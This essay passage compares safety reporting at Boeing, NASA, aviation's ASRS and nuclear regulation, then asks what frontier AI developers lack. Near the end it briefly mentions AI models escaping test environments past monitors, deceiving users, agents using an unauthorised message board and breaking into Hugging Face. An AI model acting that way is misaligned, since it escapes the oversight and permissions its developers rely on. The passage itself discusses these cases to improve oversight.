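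Both crashes involved software called MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, so its nose tended to rise in some manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by automatically pushing the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Several people at Boeing had seen parts of the danger. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic majority published in 2020 after an 18-month investigation, describes a simulator test from 2012. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly and found the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Boeing did not report the test result to the FAA. The committee accepted that no rule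 had required the company to do so, but called the company's silence inexcusable.

In late 2015, an engineer in Boeing's certification unit asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The engineer was right to ask and was acting for the FAA, but the concern was discussed only inside Boeing. The FAA did not hear of it, and the design kept its single sensor.

In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and allowed it to move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far. Around the same time, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA group that sets pilot training to leave MCAS out of the manual. The group agreed, believing that the system still activated only in rare high-speed conditions. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud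 in 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers did not keep him properly informed. Other FAA staff knew about the expanded version, so the agency's departments had also failed to share information with each other.

The committee's investigators also found evidence of pressure on the certification unit. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the unit members who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey suggests that Boeing had reason to know of the problem before the MAX entered service, though it doesn't show how many members gave in to the pressure.

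FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists too. More than a dozen specialists wanted stronger protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the committee that agency managers had sided with Boeing. The rudder cables played no part in the crashes, but his evidence suggests that replacing Boeing's employees with government ones would not by itself have protected specialists from being overruled.

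Boeing acknowledged mistakes and said it had made fundamental changes. The committee found that the MAX had complied with the FAA's rules, as interpreted at the time. As Vaughan had found at NASA, following an approved procedure could still lead to disaster.

### The 2020 law and the fear that remained

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's certification unit and assign advisers to them. Supervisors who interfere with a unit member's official work face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and their employees gained the whistleblower protection that airline staff already had. The Act also required a review by outside experts.

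That panel met from March 2023 to February 2024, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* credits Boeing with moving unit members into a separate reporting line, which gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate. But retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide whom the company lays off first. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers' behaviour changed or they received new assignments they hadn't asked for.

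Other findings help to explain why employees hesitated:

- A manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion could also be the person investigating that employee's safety report.
- Some engineers in the unit still reported to their old supervisors in practice, whatever the new organisation chart said.
- Employees doubted that Boeing's "Speak Up" reporting system was really anonymous.
- Most preferred to tell their manager, but the panel couldn't verify that anyone recorded and followed up those reports.

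The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its measures to protect unit members were working, and Boeing supplied none. Product safety determined only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022. FAA staff said managers at their own agency had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either.

The panel didn't publish a count, so we can't reliably tell from the interviews how common retaliation was. They do show that employees could still fear it even with a law against interference and a new reporting line in place. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone.

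A few weeks before the panel finished its work, part of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX blew off in mid-flight. The FAA limited Boeing to building 38 of the aircraft a month, but has since relaxed its controls. In 2025 it renewed the certification unit's authority for three years, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for individual MAX and 787 aircraft every other week. In July 2026 it handed the inspections for these certificates back to Boeing entirely, after finding that the company's inspectors and its own had reached similar results. By then the monthly limit had risen to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

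Having FAA and Boeing inspectors alternate weeks gave the FAA a useful comparison, but it was a weaker test than the surprise back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat, because Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing results and the two groups inspected different aircraft. The comparison also covered only finished aircraft. MCAS was a design fault, so inspectors at the end of the production line could have correctly passed every MAX without noticing it.

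The FAA now approves new designs more slowly. It certified the smallest version, the MAX 7, only in August 2026. AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) says requirements in the post-crash legislation significantly prolonged the process. The largest, the MAX 10, followed in October (OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026)). The delays show that the law changed what the FAA demands, but not whether unit members now feel safe refusing an approval, and no survey published since the panel's report appears to answer that.

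### Knowledge, authority and the schedule

| | Who knew of the danger | Who could have stopped it | Deadline or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers, and managers at Thiokol and Marshall | Thiokol's managers, or NASA's launch officials | A launch that NASA had already postponed |
| Columbia | Engineers suspected damage but couldn't confirm it | After launch, only mission managers could pursue pictures or a rescue | A space station deadline in February 2004 |
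| 737 MAX | Boeing engineers and pilots, each with part of the picture | Boeing's managers or the FAA | Competition with Airbus, and the cost of pilot training |

Thiokol's managers had more power than they seem to have realized. Hardy had said that he wouldn't launch over their objection, so they only had to repeat it to stop the launch. At Boeing, no single person clearly understood the whole danger. The test pilot knew how slowly a pilot might react, the unit member had asked about the sensor, and the FAA's training group believed that MCAS hardly ever operated. Someone whose job was to put these facts together would have helped more than a channel for reporting fears.

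The effect of schedule pressure is the hardest to measure. Boisjoly felt the pressure strongly on the night of the teleconference, while Mason said it made little difference to him. When a reporter asked how much it had influenced decisions about the foam, a Columbia board member called this "impossible to quantify" (SpaceRef). The evidence is more concrete at Boeing, which had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing therefore had a direct financial reason to make MCAS seem like something pilots didn't need to learn about.

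All three accounts are also subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. In experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1975, people who knew how an event had ended judged that ending to have been more likely than people who didn't know. Launch officials who said after Challenger that they would have stopped the launch also knew the outcome. Investigators also have a reason to search the files for every memo that mentions O-rings, but not for memos expressing equal worry about parts that never failed.

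When managers overrule a warning and nothing goes wrong, no one writes an inquiry report. Suppose engineers seriously object to 40 of 200 launches, managers overrule them every time, and two of those 40 launches end in disaster. Someone who reads only the accident reports will see the two launches where the engineers were right and miss the 38 that went well despite their objections. People at the teleconference made the same mistake when they looked at the damaged flights and left out the rest.

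But the full files might not vindicate the managers. If none of the other 160 launches failed, the engineers would have identified the dangerous launches remarkably well, and a 5% chance of killing the crew would justify waiting for a warmer day. Some of the failures at NASA and Boeing could also be recognised without hindsight. On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger launched, the officials responsible could have been told that the booster's engineers opposed the launch.

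## How do aviation and nuclear power get staff to report dangers, and does it work?

When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, he urged AI companies to borrow safety methods from aviation and nuclear power. Both industries try to learn about dangers before an accident. In American aviation, staff can report to an outside body that has no power to punish them. Nuclear workers have legal protection and a regulator that investigates their complaints, and their employers also pay for a private organisation that inspects every plant.

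### Why pilots send their mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

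The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, which could discourage them from reporting their own mistakes to it. The FAA decided it would learn more if the reports went to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying and NASA running it. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let the system's analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

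A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes what happened. A strip at the top of the form holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that someone should fix, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority.
3. The analysts group reports of the same event and pick some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
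4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
5. The analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, add the report to a public database and destroy the original.

NASA leaves names on reports in only two cases. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The FAA has promised not to ask for any other reports or use them against anyone, and its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

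Reporters also get limited immunity. Suppose a pilot accidentally descends 400 feet below the assigned altitude and radar records it. The FAA can't use the pilot's report, but it can use the radar data, and it may formally find that the pilot broke a rule. It will still not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was accidental.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
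- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves the last point. In the cost-benefit model of silence, an employee loses something by speaking up. But a pilot who has made an honest mistake can lose more by keeping quiet, because radar may have recorded the mistake anyway and the pilot can get the waiver only by filing a report.

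The waiver covers penalties from the FAA, but a worker may be more afraid of being punished by their employer. NASA runs a similar system for railways, in which agreements between the government and participating companies can also protect workers who report dangers from action by their employer, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement* (2025).

### From a report to a repair

In 2023, ASRS sent an alert about a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits for permission to continue. A published chart and the controllers' chart showed opposite directions for the loop at one beacon in the Chicago control centre's airspace. A crew following its chart could have turned one way when the controller expected the other. An FAA office confirmed the error, warned the centre and promised corrected charts by 5 October. Nobody had broken a rule, so enforcement staff would have had no reason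 to investigate.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives this example and another from Los Angeles, where the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that crews might miss in bad weather, even though the marking already met the official standard. NASA has no authority to order such fixes, so in both cases it had to rely on someone else to make them.

The system now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month. In total, it has received over 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or roughly one for every 250 reports. NASA's contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year. Airlines forward around 85% of the reports from their own internal systems, so most reporters don't have to fill in a second form.

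So many reports are hard to process. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest some years ago that analysts read every report but fully processed only about 20%. Funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept rising.

The totals also can't show how often something happens. If dangerous events fall from 1,000 to 800 a year while the share that people report rises from 20% to 40%, reports go up from 200 to 320 although flying has become safer. Reports can also fall without flying becoming safer. In August 2025 the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a separate reporting programme, saw its reports fall and warned that fewer people might be taking part, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). ASRS received 39% fewer reports in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, than in 2019.

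For the same reason, nobody can say how many crashes ASRS has prevented, as NASA acknowledges. The best evidence is the record of particular repairs and of rules the reports helped shape, such as the 1981 ban on non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

### When the warnings arrive and nobody acts

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists among the causes a helicopter route that ran directly beneath a landing path. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport but did not analyse it properly or act on it in time.

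Staff had also spoken up. After an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing, a group formed to study helicopter traffic around the airport. It recommended moving or eliminating the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The NTSB included the failure to act on such recommendations in its probable cause for the collision.

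The crash shows what can happen after a warning gets through. These controllers were not afraid to speak, and their concern reached the right agency, but nobody had to answer them by a deadline and give reasons for refusing. The NTSB's summary does not mention ASRS, so the crash is not a direct test of it.

### How nuclear law protects a worker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. It can fine their operators, ban individuals from the industry and suspend a plant's licence. A nuclear worker who suffers retaliation can go to the Department of Labor, which can get the worker's job back, and to the NRC, which can punish the employer.

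The worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, a limit Congress extended from 30 days, according to the department's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851*. The law divides the burden of proof between worker and employer much as California's frontier AI law does, as the text in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* shows. OSHA explains that either side can appeal the department's first decision to a judge and then to a review board, and that a worker still waiting after 365 days can go to federal court.

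The NRC handles both safety warnings and complaints of retaliation, which it calls "allegations", meaning unverified claims that something is wrong. Its staff break each allegation into separate concerns, then inspect the plant, ask the company for a response, or pass suspected deliberate wrongdoing to the agency's investigators. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* reports 261 allegations in 2024. Over five years, the agency confirmed about 22% of the concerns about reactors.

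Since 1996 the NRC has also expected every plant to have a "safety conscious work environment", in which staff feel free to raise concerns and managers deal with them promptly. The NRC's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) made this expectation a policy, which is weaker than a regulation. The NRC later considered a standard approach, with warning signs to monitor and remedies it could impose on plants that failed to meet the expectation, but it has kept the policy instead.

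Plants usually also run an employee concerns programme, an office outside the chain of command where workers can report a problem without going through their own manager. The company still pays the people who run it.

### A control room where operators stopped telling their managers

Saint Lucie, a two-reactor plant in Florida, shows how these parts work together. The NRC received four allegations from people working there in 2023 and 20 in 2024. The national median was three, and the NRC looks more closely at a site of that size when it receives more than three times the median.

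Inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors. They concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a "chilled work environment", in which most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own managers. The 12 people interviewed from other departments said they felt free to speak, but most were hesitant to use the employee concerns programme. Two later inspections checked what the company had done to fix the problem, and the second, in March 2025, found no new problems.

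Quad Cities, a plant in Illinois, crossed the same threshold that year with 11 allegations. Inspectors spoke to 179 people there and found the atmosphere adequate. The NRC used the rise in complaints to decide where to look, but it needed the interviews to find out what, if anything, was wrong. This is a sensible way to use the numbers, since a plant where everyone is frightened might send in no complaints.

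The NRC upheld no complaints of retaliation at Saint Lucie in 2024, even though it confirmed that operators were afraid to speak up. To prove retaliation, investigators have to connect a particular manager's decision to a particular worker's warning. Both findings can be correct because staff can widely believe that speaking up is unwise even when investigators cannot prove that connection.

National figures show the same gap:

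| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Retaliation investigations opened, fiscal 2021 | 11 |
| Retaliation investigations opened, fiscal 2025 | 23 |
| Yearly average in the four years before the pandemic | 40 |
| Retaliation complaints from 2024 confirmed by April 2025 | 0, with most of those worth investigating still open |
| Major enforcement actions in 2024 that followed confirmed retaliation | 0 |
| Fines proposed for reactor operators, 2024 and 2025 | 0 |

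The counts of investigations come from the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report*. The pre-pandemic average comes from *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that defends nuclear companies. The firm also noticed that the investigators had stopped publishing how many of their cases confirmed wrongdoing.

The zeros are hard to interpret. Few complaints may have been justified, but of the 2024 complaints that had enough evidence to investigate and were already closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation. Some of these workers may have settled privately, and others may have given up. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* treats a low number of fines as good news because it means companies are correcting their own violations. That reasoning works for a faulty valve but is less convincing for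 retaliation, where the company would have to report its own managers. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) confirms that reactor operators faced no proposed fines in 2025 either.

In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the regulator, praises the NRC's work on culture at power plants. But it also cites surveys in which too many of the NRC's own employees feared reprisals for disagreeing with its official conclusions.

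### Millstone and Davis-Besse

Two older cases show what this system can do at its strongest, and what it can miss.

In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, found that staff at the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut were moving all its fuel into a storage pool during refuelling. They sometimes did this about 65 hours after shutdown, although the rules required them to wait 250 hours. The hot fuel put more strain on the pool's cooling than the plant had planned for. Galatis pressed his managers for nearly two years before he went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where he learned that its staff had known about the practice for years. In March 1996 *Time* magazine put him on its cover.

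By the end of that month all three Millstone reactors had shut down. An NRC review found that the plant had been hostile to dissent for years and that the NRC had also handled workers' concerns badly. In October the NRC ordered the company to hire an independent team to oversee how it treated employees who raised concerns. Millstone 3 restarted in July 1998 and Millstone 2 in 1999, but Millstone 1 never did. In 1999 the company pleaded guilty to 25 federal crimes and paid $10 million.

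The law against retaliation was in force throughout, but it did not get Millstone's managers to listen to workers. They changed course when the company could not sell electricity until outsiders were satisfied that workers could speak up. The two-year shutdown cost the company far more than any fine, which gave it an unusually strong reason to want staff to raise concerns. Nobody can separate the effect of the oversight team from that of new managers and heavy publicity.

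At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the main problem was that people saw the warning signs and explained them away. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

The acid had been leaking for years. Rust particles were clogging air filters so quickly that staff changed them every day or two, and a photograph from 2000 shows rust-coloured deposits streaming from the lid. NRC inspectors at the site had access to a report containing that photograph, yet the agency gave the plant good marks in its colour-coded ratings. This was another case of the normalisation of deviance, as staff came to treat changing the filters as routine maintenance instead of asking where the rust was coming from.

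The NRC nearly caught the fault in autumn 2001, when its staff, worried about cracks at similar reactors, drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse for inspection by 31 December. After the operator, FirstEnergy, objected, the staff let the plant run until 16 February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that concern for the company's finances had played a large part in that decision, but the NRC's chairman disputed this finding.

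The role of one engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, is still contested. He said he had pushed for a full cleaning of the lid and that FirstEnergy fired him for raising safety concerns. The NRC accused him of recording that the lid was clean when it wasn't and barred him from the industry for five years, and in 2008 a jury convicted him of misleading the agency. FirstEnergy paid a $5.45 million fine and later another $28 million to avoid prosecution. A worker can apparently both see a danger and help conceal it, which is one reason to record what workers ask for and who refuses.

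Protecting staff from retaliation would have done little about the rust, because most of the people who changed the filters had not decided to stay silent. Like Boeing, the plant needed someone to put the separate clues together.

### The industry's own inspectors

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 frightened every nuclear company in America. Later that year, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to INPO and helps fund it.

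Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of experienced staff, some borrowed from other companies, to each plant for about two weeks. They watch people work, compare the plant with the best in the industry and grade it from 1 to 5. The plant's managers and their chief executive hear the results in detail, but the public does not. Chief executives also learn at a closed annual meeting how their plants compare with those of their peers.

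Nuclear companies take INPO's grades seriously for three reasons. Executives dislike looking bad in front of the few dozen people whose opinion they value most. A mutual insurer owned by the same companies uses the grades when setting premiums. The NRC also backs INPO and can close a plant.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO began to work only after the regulator had cut off the plant's income. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing assessment for the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

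In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that INPO had transformed the nuclear industry. The main reason, which the title refers to, was the companies' common fate. After Three Mile Island, each company believed that an accident at the worst plant in the country could close the best one, so it had a selfish interest in the others' safety. Rees thought that this, together with shared professional standards and the threat of NRC action, let INPO demand more than the law required. Its inspectors could criticise problems such as sloppy habits, which a regulator would have struggled to write a rule against.

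The average American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. But the NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and plants earned more when they shut down less. INPO covered every plant at once, so its plants can't be compared with plants outside it. Rees explains well how INPO could have led to the improvement, but he can't show how much of it INPO caused.

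Critics object mainly to the secrecy. People who live near a reactor can't find out its grade, and researchers can't check whether plants with poor grades went on to have more trouble. Critical Mass, a project of the advocacy group Public Citizen, sued to get INPO reports from the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency keep them confidential. INPO's defenders answer that staff speak more openly to inspectors whose report won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. They are probably right, but the secrecy would also protect a lenient inspector. Millstone and Davis-Besse were both members of INPO while their problems grew, and outsiders can't easily tell whether INPO missed the problems or warned managers who ignored it.

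### What AI has and lacks

Each of these arrangements depends on conditions that hold only partly for frontier developers.

| Arrangement | What AI has now | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to a neutral body, as with ASRS | Staff who see near misses, and faults that several companies may share | A trusted recipient, immunity from the employer, and a crowd large enough to hide in |
| Legal protection | A similar burden of proof in California, for some employees | A federal law, and cover for most contractors |
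| A regulator that investigates workers' warnings | Officials in California and the EU who can receive them | Inspectors on site, and a settled American power to stop work |
| Employee concerns programmes | Anonymous channels, which California requires at large developers | Outside checks on whether staff trust them |
| Inspection by peers, as with INPO | A handful of companies, an industry forum and a common fear of new rules | Mutual inspection, shared liability and a strong regulator behind it |

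ASRS depends less on agreement about what to report because it accepts anything that someone thinks unsafe, including a confusing painted "X". But its immunity depends on clear rules, such as the requirement that a pilot stay at the assigned altitude. Some AI events are nearly as clear. It is a factual question whether a model that was supposed to stay in a closed test environment reached the internet, so the engineer whose monitor missed nine escapes in fifty has something definite to report. It is much harder to establish whether a model tried to deceive its user, and two companies could count such cases quite differently.

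Immunity would also have to work differently, because AI engineers fear punishment by their employer and hold no government licence that an agency could promise not to suspend. The railway system is therefore a better model than the aviation one. A company could agree in advance not to discipline an engineer who promptly reports an honest mistake, such as accidentally giving a model internet access, while keeping the right to punish deliberate leaks. No frontier developer appears to have signed such an agreement with an outside body.

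Similar events are easier to compare in aviation and nuclear power than in AI. ASRS can compare thousands of flights into the same airports, and the NRC oversees 95 reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and they replace their models every few months. Their agents can produce huge numbers of incidents, but these may have very few causes. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the same unauthorised message board, but a safety analyst would learn roughly one lesson from that, about a badly isolated store of software packages.

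Still, sharing even one lesson can be enough to prevent an accident. TWA 514 crashed because a warning had stayed inside a single airline. If two developers use the same software to isolate their models, a gap that one finds probably exists at the other, and it may outlast several generations of models. A neutral body could help soonest by passing on such findings, and it would need only a few good reports. It would also be cheap if its costs were similar to those of ASRS. METR recently raised more than twenty times what NASA pays each year to process the nation's aviation reports.

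A regulator that can stop the work is harder to replace. Washington's use of export controls against Anthropic shows that it has some form of this power, but no published rule explains when officials would use it, and the European AI Office has power only within the EU. Neither Washington nor the AI Office has done what the NRC did at Millstone, where it kept the reactors closed until independent interviewers found that staff were willing to speak up. Without the threat of a shutdown, an AI version of INPO would write accurate criticism that executives could ignore, as INPO did at Peach Bottom before 1987.

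AI companies share almost no liability for one another's accidents. If a nuclear accident exhausts the responsible plant's own insurance of about $500 million, federal law requires the owner of every other large reactor to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Across 95 reactors, that is about $15 billion, which gives each company a reason to care how the others behave. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI, while its rivals lost nothing and may have gained customers.

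Competition makes this worse. In INPO's early years, most nuclear companies sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so they risked little by showing a visiting engineer from another company how their plant worked. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic for two weeks would learn valuable secrets. Peer inspection in AI would probably have to use people who work for none of the companies, and would then lose some of the peer pressure that Rees thought so important.

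Anonymity may be the hardest condition for AI companies to meet. A report about a confusing runway at a busy airport could have come from any of hundreds of pilots. If only six people at an AI company read the monitoring logs, a manager can narrow a report about those logs to six people even with the engineer's name removed. A manager who remembers who complained at the last meeting may be able to identify the engineer right away. The NRC does not publish figures for most small employers because a company could use them to work out who had contacted the agency.

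A neutral body could better conceal the engineer's identity by combining reports from several companies, leaving out the date and waiting a few months before publishing. It could also send the same warning to every developer without revealing which one had the fault. But the engineer's own company has to know which monitor failed, and how, to repair it before a release twelve days away, and those details are the most likely to identify the engineer.
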